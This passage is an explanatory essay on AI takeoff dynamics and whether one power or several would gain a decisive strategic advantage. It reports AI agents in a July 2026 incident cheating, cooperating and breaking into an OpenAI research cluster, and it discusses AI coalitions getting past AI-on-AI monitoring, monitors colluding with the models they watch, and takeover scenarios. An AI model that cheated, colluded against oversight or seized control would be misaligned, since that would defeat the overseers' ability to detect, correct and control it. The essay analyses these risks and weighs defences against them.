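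Copies can also drift apart as they receive different instructions, build up different memories or go through further training. Even different circumstances can divide them. One of the July agents started a project that relied on volunteers, then backed out when its own turn came to run a riskier version, reasoning that the group would learn too little to justify the risk to its own task. Copies with more serious differences might stay united if they could inspect each other and restore any copy that had changed. Otherwise, the population would break into factions and lose its shared DSA once the copies' aims diverged too far. The outcome would be multipolar if no faction could defeat the rest, but a faction that controlled most of the chips might keep the DSA for itself.

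AIs from rival firms can trade with each other without sharing aims. Prices determine how they split the gains, and courts enforce their contracts. They may also keep their agreements without courts if they expect to deal with each other again. Suppose each of two AIs gains 3 units a year from an honest partnership. One that cheats gains 5 units in the first year and 1 a year after that, because its partner no longer trusts it. Each AI can then expect to gain at least as much from honesty as from cheating if the chance that they will still be dealing with each other the next year is always at least a half.

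These bargains would cover chips, designs and electricity, not a plan for ruling the world. The outcome would be multipolar, with nobody holding a DSA even if AIs produce nearly everything. People could still lose their incomes and political influence without any AI plotting against them, as in the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe.

AIs that agree only on excluding humans would resemble the Allies of the Second World War, who agreed on defeating Germany and little else. Many safety schemes rely on one AI to police another. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, an interview with Patel, Shulman explains that such a coalition could get past these guards, because if all the AIs want a takeover and act at the same moment, none is left to stop the others.

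The hardest part of a joint takeover would be dividing the gains. Repeated dealings keep trading partners honest, but after a takeover the strongest AI might no longer need its allies. A weaker AI that foresaw this might instead warn people in return for protection. Developers could encourage such warnings by promising to reward AIs that report a plot, if the AIs believed the promise.

The coalition would be more stable if its members could verify each other's intentions, or jointly build an AI that they all trusted to enforce the bargain. The coalition could then have a DSA over humanity even though no member had one alone. If it took over, people would lose control whether its members then shared power in a multipolar outcome or one of them defeated the others.

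### Christiano's argument for a collective takeover

Paul Christiano argued in the Hinton Lectures, a series on AI safety held in Toronto in November 2026, that AIs might soon act together against people and win. He defines a takeover as a situation in which AIs pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, as people do today. Anyone who tried to stop them would have as little effect as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

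His argument starts with training, where developers reward models for high scores. The models therefore learn to pursue high scores, and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. According to the summary Christiano and Wiblin published with the lectures, penalising this sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. If most AIs go through similar training, they could end up with similar goals without agreeing on anything.

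Christiano says that if the next four years bring as much progress as the period since 2018, there could be billions of AIs that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026). They could use hacking, manipulation, new weapons and robots.

He thinks the July incident followed almost the same course as a takeover would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. More capable AIs with the same fault might realize that people could discover the cheating and undo it. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) reports his view that the conflict could then grow, with the AIs taking control of one company, spreading through the internet, absorbing other companies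 and recruiting human allies until they had displaced humanity.

Switching the AIs off could be difficult by then. Many people would have to agree to do it, and the AIs could disrupt their efforts to agree. Companies and countries that gave up their AIs would also be at a disadvantage to those that kept theirs.

Christiano thinks the chance of a takeover would be about 50% if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes they will be more careful, but still considers the risk over the next three years high. He says he has no quantitative model behind these estimates and no past cases to compare with, so they are only his judgement.

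The early steps of this argument have better evidence than the later ones. The July agents cheated, cooperated and broke into other systems, but they did not try to displace people, and Wijk and colleagues found that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Zvi Mowshowitz identifies the claim that such an incident could snowball as a key point of disagreement. He finds the claim plausible but lists several ways the incident could end better. An AI might get its reward and not care about further control, or it might decide that going on was too risky. People might also notice the problem while they could still fix it.

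However, Christiano's AIs could divide the gains more easily than a coalition that wanted land or factories. One AI's high score does not lower another's, so all of them could benefit if people lost control of the grading. They would compete only if each wanted ever more resources to protect its own score.

### Why AIs might stay divided

Hanson doubts that AI takeovers deserve special concern. According to a critic commenting on *Why not wait on AI risk*, he reasons that people already risk coups by other people, so we should worry more about AI only if we have a special reason, such as Yudkowsky's belief that progress comes in large jumps. The critic answers that Christiano is worried even though he does not expect such jumps. Hanson therefore has other arguments to address, though they may be wrong.

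Competition gives owners a reason to keep their AIs loyal. If a firm's purchasing AI secretly favoured a rival's AI, the firm would lose money and could replace its AI. An AI that helped other AIs at its owner's expense would therefore have to keep hiding the losses. Owners also differ in what they want and where they operate, so a conspiracy that escaped one company's auditors might not escape another's.

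If AIs own property, the law gives them a reason to stay loyal, because it protects them from each other as well as from people. Suppose ten equally strong AIs are considering a takeover. If it succeeds, each gets a tenth of the world's wealth, and if it fails, they lose everything.

| Wealth AIs already hold | Share of each AI now | Share after a takeover | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
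| 10% | 1% | 10% | over 10% |
| 50% | 5% | 10% | over 50% |
| 90% | 9% | 10% | over 90% |

As AIs get richer, a takeover becomes easier but they have less to gain from it. This assumes that they value wealth in proportion to its amount and that the law lets them keep it. Today an AI's earnings belong to its owner, so an AI that wanted wealth for itself would risk only its existence by attempting a takeover.

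Some people want to use the divisions between AIs as a safeguard. In *“Superintelligence.com” Founder’s Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*, Craig Kaplan, the founder of Superintelligence.com, told Shapira that a network of many AIs would be safer because they could check each other's work faster than humans can think. Kaplan, who is promoting such a network, thinks his plan could cut the risk of extinction from 10 percent to below 0.01 percent. A thousandfold reduction would require the checking AIs to fail almost independently of those they check.

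The July incident is a reason to doubt that they would. The attackers included two different models that cooperated, although both came from OpenAI. Cotra does not think GPT-5.6 Sol deliberately hid anything when it analysed the attack, but says the investigators would have found it very hard to tell if it had. She worries that future monitors might collude with the AIs they are supposed to watch. A monitor from a rival developer would probably be less likely to collude, but the incident did not test this.

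Sotala objected in 2016 that people who played AIs off against each other might be harmed in the resulting conflict, and that superintelligent AIs would be more likely to manipulate people than to be manipulated by them. Having more AI projects also makes it more likely that at least one will lose control of its AI. If each of ten projects had an independent 5 percent chance of losing control, there would be about a 40 percent chance that at least one would. The other projects' AIs might be able to contain an AI that escaped, but only if they did not side with it.

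Law and competition therefore protect people best while those who enforce the rules are outside any coalition of AIs. Governments could weaken this protection if they used copies of a few similar models to run their armies, police and courts. Many members of a coalition would then already be working for the authorities, so the coalition would not have to defeat them.

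## From a lead in AI to one winner or several

When AIs don't act together as one power, the outcome depends on whether any project gets far enough ahead to overcome all the others. This depends largely on how long the takeoff lasts and how far behind the closest rival is when the takeoff begins.

Bostrom compared these two periods in *Superintelligence*. If a takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project to begin one will almost certainly finish before any other begins. If it lasts years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. A takeoff of months could have either outcome.

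Gaps in past technology races have varied a lot. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, but the United States launched its first satellite less than four months after the Soviet Union. Bostrom thought better surveillance might shorten such gaps without closing them, because even a rival that could watch everything the leader did might need many months to switch to a better approach.

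### How a lead in months becomes a lead in capability

Suppose a follower repeats the leader's path exactly, *g* months later, and capability doubles every *d* months. While both are growing, the leader's capability is 2^(*g*/*d*) times the follower's.

| Gap | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every month | Doubling every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 2 times | 20 times |
| 3 months | 1.4 times | 8 times | about 8,000 times |
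| 6 months | 2 times | 64 times | 67 million times |

Ord also argues, without giving numbers, that when AI speeds up AI research, the leader pulls further ahead of a rival a few months behind, which makes a winner-takes-all outcome more likely.

The calculation assumes that the follower grows as fast as the leader did at the same stage, and that the leader neither helps nor hinders it. It also needs a meaningful unit of capability, such as the number of AIs a given set of chips can run, because a test score eight times as high may mean very little.

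Growth also has to continue for as long as the gap lasts. Suppose software doubles every week but reaches a limit after ten doublings. The leader reaches the limit in ten weeks, at 1,024 times its starting level, before a follower three months (13 weeks) behind has begun. The follower then grows at the same rate and draws level in week 23. The leader is more than a hundred times ahead for about ten weeks, but then loses its lead unless it has used the time to gain something the follower can't quickly reproduce, such as factories or control of the follower's computers.

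If the ten doublings took six months each, the takeoff would last five years, and the same follower would never be more than a factor of 1.4 behind.

### Whether a slow takeoff prevents domination

Many people conclude from arithmetic like this that a slow takeoff would rule out a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). Whether they are right matters because, as Sotala explains in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016), it would be much more important for developers to get an AI's values right on the first try if the AI could gain a DSA very quickly.

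Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that one project could gain a DSA even in a slow takeoff. He accepted Christiano's picture of a takeoff that resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times as fast. As Kokotajlo restates the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, a country with a 30-year technological lead during or after the Industrial Revolution could plausibly have taken over the world. At the faster speed, a lead of four months to three years should be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology, and a project might keep one for a few years by hiding its discoveries. It could use everyone else's public discoveries as well as its own secret ones, so it would not have to discover more than the rest of the world combined.

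Kokotajlo realised a few months later that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time, and he eventually withdrew the argument. Suppose the leader has 100 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival discovers 100 ideas a year, so the leader is a year ahead. If the rival speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 100 ideas put the leader only about five weeks ahead. To stay a year ahead, the leader would need 1,000 ideas that the rival lacks.

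Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. The same happens if each project relies on its own discoveries, as the table above assumes. But if 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance between them grows only slightly, so the gap in time shrinks greatly. For example, a leader that stays 1.4 times as capable as its rival is three months ahead when capability doubles every six months, but only half a week ahead when it doubles every week.

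The outcome therefore depends on where the acceleration comes from. If it comes from a laboratory's own AI and the laboratory keeps the results private, the laboratory can maintain its lead in time while its lead in capability grows. If it comes from products and papers that everyone can use, rivals speed up too.

Kokotajlo concluded that a widely distributed takeoff makes a decisive strategic advantage unlikely, though he still thought a slow takeoff could lead to one. He guessed that a company with 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough to gain one. Christiano agreed that a major nation might pull ahead and win a war easily, but did not think a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company, or the AIs that had taken it over, might not need to fight, because it could gain control of its own government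 through lobbying and activism, with AI's help. This would avoid the military obstacles, but many officials and competitors would have reason to resist.

### What shrinks a lead and what widens it

Spies, hackers and departing employees carry ideas to rivals, but Kokotajlo expects these leaks to speed up much less than research does. Today, a secret that takes a year to leak gives a rival year-old ideas. If AI produced ten years' worth of progress in that year, the secret would be nearly useless by then. Stealing a trained model is more serious, because the thief gets the results of all the earlier research in one file, though the thief still needs chips to run it.

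Leaks by staff might stop once AIs had replaced the people who knew the secrets. Keeping those secrets would then depend on the AIs' loyalty and the security of the laboratory's computers. In July 2026, AI agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, which is a reason not to take either for granted.

Announcing a result can also help rivals. In 2024 OpenAI presented o1, its first reasoning model, with a graph showing performance rising as the model used more inference compute. Forethought thinks this alone made similar systems much easier to build. Buyers can take apart physical products such as chips and robots to learn how they work.

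Selling access to a model lets rivals train their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. In *On Kimi K3* (July 2026), Mowshowitz judged that the Chinese company Moonshot had clearly distilled some of Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Claude. But he attributed many of Kimi K3's gains to its size, since it was the largest open model at the time. Distillation can therefore help a follower narrow the gap, but the follower still needs a lot of compute and skill.

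American companies and the US government have tried to make it harder for Chinese laboratories to catch up. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October 2026, and that the US government tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese firms through data centres elsewhere in Asia. The article forecasts that Chinese models, now three to six months behind Western ones, could fall about nine months behind, but several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress.

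The surest way to protect a lead is to use the best model only in-house. If rivals are three months behind the models a laboratory releases, and it holds back its best model for four months, its real lead is seven months. It can also use that model to speed up its own research. But it gives up revenue that could have paid for chips, and Kokotajlo lists the risk of losing to competitors that sell their innovations as one of the factors that shorten a lead. A laboratory could compromise by selling its model's services but refusing requests to do AI research.

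A lead can also help a project get further ahead. The leading project attracts staff and investors more easily, and a product with more users may supply more data. Forethought adds that better algorithms let a company get more out of each chip, so it could afford to outbid its rivals and might buy most of the world's AI compute. It could also sabotage its rivals or lobby for rules that hold them back.

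### The gaps in late 2026

On public tests, the leading American companies are very close. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 the highest score on its Intelligence Index, 65, but only at maximum effort. At a lower setting, the top models tie at 62, as Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scores 47, according to Tom's Hardware.

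The lead has also changed hands. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's rate of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in 2024, which put it ahead of everyone else for a time. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025, from a slightly higher starting rate, and it overtook OpenAI. So a follower may repeat the leader's acceleration a year later and still overtake it. But progress was slow enough then to make up for a year's delay, which might not be possible if capability doubled every month.

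Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give some idea of how quickly capabilities spread. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looks up each open model's score on an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time, and finds the first day a publicly available closed model reached that score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, because the lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

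Other measures give longer gaps. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public benchmarks with results on private ones, whose questions are not published.

| Source | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open model on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Average on its capabilities index since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks models can do, data to 1 September 2026 | 4.4 months |
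| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Developers may tune their models to well-known public tests, so the private benchmarks could be a better guide to ordinary use.

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, also estimates that the length of tasks open models can do doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about a year. However, Mozilla promotes open models, and its data end before the latest closed models came out. Anyone who downloaded an open model would also need many AI chips to run a large AI workforce. Mozilla's configuration for running Kimi K3 lists 64 or more.

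All these comparisons leave out companies' unreleased models, and Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. OpenAI partly disclosed its position in November 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record on log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

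Microsoft then tested its own MAI-2 Base on the same data. It scored 0.819, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Mowshowitz. OpenAI already had a model at about 0.76, the level at which the company says its models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Its next internal model is further ahead.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity has fallen by about 0.156 a year since early 2026, seven times as fast as before. At that pace, Microsoft's model was at least four and a half months behind OpenAI's best in pretraining, the first main stage of training. The comparison doesn't cover the later stage, in which models learn by trial and error to solve problems and write code.

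The acceleration also means that a one-month lead is now a larger gap in capability. Three months of OpenAI's progress used to lower log-perplexity by about 0.006, and now lowers it by about 0.039. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz wrote that the model was fewer months behind than its predecessors, "but the months are denser now".

None of the public gaps looks close to a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). At Mozilla's doubling time for closed models, a three-month lead means the leader's models can complete tasks about one and a half times as long as its rivals' models can. A lead would become dangerous mainly if progress sped up a great deal and the laggards could not copy it, or if a company had a private lead much longer than the public ones.

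### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

A leader in AI might be able to dominate the world without attacking anyone. Forethought asks whether the leading country could outgrow the others until it produced nearly all of the world's output. If all economies grow at the same constant rate, their shares of world output never change. But if AI supplies the labour, a country can spend its extra output on more AI workers, who produce still more, and a larger economy may grow faster than a smaller one.

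Suppose two self-contained economies start with 60 and 40 percent of world output, and each has a percentage growth rate proportional to its size. When the larger one has grown tenfold, it produces 86 percent of the total. When it has grown a hundredfold, it produces 98 percent.

Countries that trade with each other grow as a bloc, so the United States, with about 25 percent of world output, could not outgrow the rest of the world on its own if the other countries traded among themselves. It would first need more than half of world output. Forethought finds it plausible that the United States could reach that share, because Britain's share rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable gain relative to the rest of the world would take the United States to around 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

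Leaving the world economy would be expensive, since no country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. But if a break in trade cut everyone's output to a third, the larger bloc would still have the larger economy. An economy that doubled every month would recover from such a loss in about seven weeks. The leader could also threaten to cut off trade to negotiate a deal that let it keep pulling ahead.

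Forethought considers the spread of technology the strongest objection to the idea that a leading country could outgrow the rest. Countries that are behind can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the 20th century. To prevent this, a government would have to stop its companies from making profitable sales abroad. Forethought thinks the leader probably could outgrow the rest if it did this, but doubts that the United States would try, because the effort would make Americans poorer for a time and exclude friendly democracies. A group that has seized power in a coup, or a bloc of democracies determined to outgrow authoritarian rivals, is more likely to try.

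A single company would find it much harder. In Forethought's example, a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of factories and equipment. It would have to double that stock every month to overtake, within nine months, the roughly $400 trillion that everyone else owns. Forethought estimated that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI arrived. At that rate the company would need almost nine years, and its monopoly would probably have ended long before then. Forethought later raised its estimate of the company's chances, because a software intelligence explosion might give the company much better AI before it started building.

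### How the four routes compare

The routes to rapid power differ in how much the leader needs from other people and firms.

| Route | What becomes abundant | What limits it | Who captures the gain | Outcome it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed explosion | Fast thinking | Making chips and running experiments | Whoever gets the new chips first | One winner if a single firm controls chip design and production, otherwise several |
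| Intelligence explosion | Research ability | Harder problems and compute for experiments | The laboratory that keeps its best AI to itself | One winner |
| Hardware overhang | Copies of an AI | Access to chips | Whoever has both the software and the chips | One winner while the software is secret, then several |
| Collective takeoff | Specialised AI services | Physical goods and reliable contracts | Owners of AIs and capital, or the AIs themselves | Several |

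An intelligence explosion favours a single winner most strongly, because much of it can happen inside one laboratory's computers. Faster chips come from factories that normally serve many customers, so rivals can buy them too. Copies of an AI need chips to run on, and several cloud companies own those chips. A collective takeoff depends on trade from the beginning, so a single AI is unlikely to keep the gains for itself, although a coalition might.

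These are tendencies, and one route can lead into another. For instance, an overhang could start an intelligence explosion. Suppose a laboratory trains an AI that does research as well as its staff, and diverts enough chips from customers to run copies that increase research labour a hundredfold. The copies have no more compute for experiments than the staff had, so total research effort rises only sevenfold under Whitfill and Wu's formula with an elasticity of 0.89. If progress speeds up in proportion, software that doubled every six months now doubles in less than a month.

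A rival reaches the same point three months later. By then the leader's software is about 11 times as efficient as the rival's, instead of 1.4 times, so the leader can run 11 times as many AIs on the same chips. If the returns to research are high enough, those AIs make the next doubling come sooner. The leader now has both an overhang and an accelerating research programme, and the rival can catch up only if it copies the leader's work or the leader's progress slows.

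Trade could spread the gains from AI to other countries. Forethought imagines American AIs showing workers in Germany how to build advanced robots with the machines they already have. Suppose the advice is worth $100 million to a German factory and costs $10 million to provide. An AI company with a monopoly could charge almost $100 million. If several companies have similar AIs, competition may push the price down towards $10million, leaving the factory with most of the benefit. The robots would also be in Germany, and if they can build more robots, the next generation would be built there too.

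Several winners are more likely than one for now, because the AI companies have nearly equal scores on public tests. A company that gained a long lead could stop selling advice and use it in its own factories instead, but it would first have to own enough factories.

### Whether several powers would last

Even if a takeoff ended with several powers, one might later pull ahead. If one power grows 10 percent faster than another, it completes 11 doublings while the other completes 10, which doubles its advantage. This takes ten years if economies double once a year, but ten months if they double every month, which leaves the slower power little time to find out why it is behind.

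Growth must slow eventually, and then others can catch up. Forethought describes how a leader might prevent this by claiming resources that nobody owns yet, especially in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that took most of the rest while it was ahead could turn a temporary lead in technology into a permanent lead in energy. Secure nuclear arsenals might keep several states on Earth independent, but would not by themselves give each a share of the resources in space.

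Alliances can also break up. In Forethought's illustration, 100 people each control an equal part of the economy. If 51 of them trade only with each other, they can outgrow the other 49. But 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Forethought thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments could hold a bloc together, and that a national government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

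Mergers create the opposite problem. Suppose three powers have 40, 35 and 25 percent of the world economy. None can outgrow the other two together, but any two can combine to outgrow the third. Whatever two partners agree on, the excluded power can offer one of them better terms to change sides. The balance could last a long time if each power switched partners whenever another became too strong, as European states often did. It would end if two powers merged so completely that neither could leave.

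AIs might find it easier than people to make such arrangements permanent. The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a scenario in which several systems become superintelligent within months of each other and divide the Earth and the space above it into cone-shaped sectors to avoid conflict. No single system rules, and the division may be stable, but people still lose control and eventually die out as the systems use up the resources people need.

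Treaties could keep several powers in balance while people still control them. Kokotajlo now works on this approach. According to Lawfare, his co-written plan, *AI 2040*, proposes that the United States and China be extremely open with each other about AI research, so that neither races ahead out of fear. AI companies have begun to discuss something similar on a smaller scale. Pachocki proposed that laboratories adopt common limits, based on log-perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their AIs well enough. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published Anthropic's own curve.

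Such a limit would tend to even out the race. If the leader stopped at the limit for six months, a follower three months behind would reach it halfway through the wait. The leader would therefore give up its advantage, and would probably agree only if it feared the next step more than the competition, or if a government required everyone to stop. Log-perplexity covers only the first stage of training, as Kaplan also notes, so a laboratory could obey a limit based on it alone and still make its models much more capable.

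Every agreement of this kind has to deal with cheating, and a cheater gains more when progress is faster. A secret project that broke a treaty for three months before anyone noticed would get 1.4 times ahead if capability doubled every six months, and eight times ahead if it doubled every month. Annual inspections might be enough at the slower pace. At the faster pace, inspectors would need to monitor data centres almost continuously, and the other parties would have to agree in advance on how to respond.
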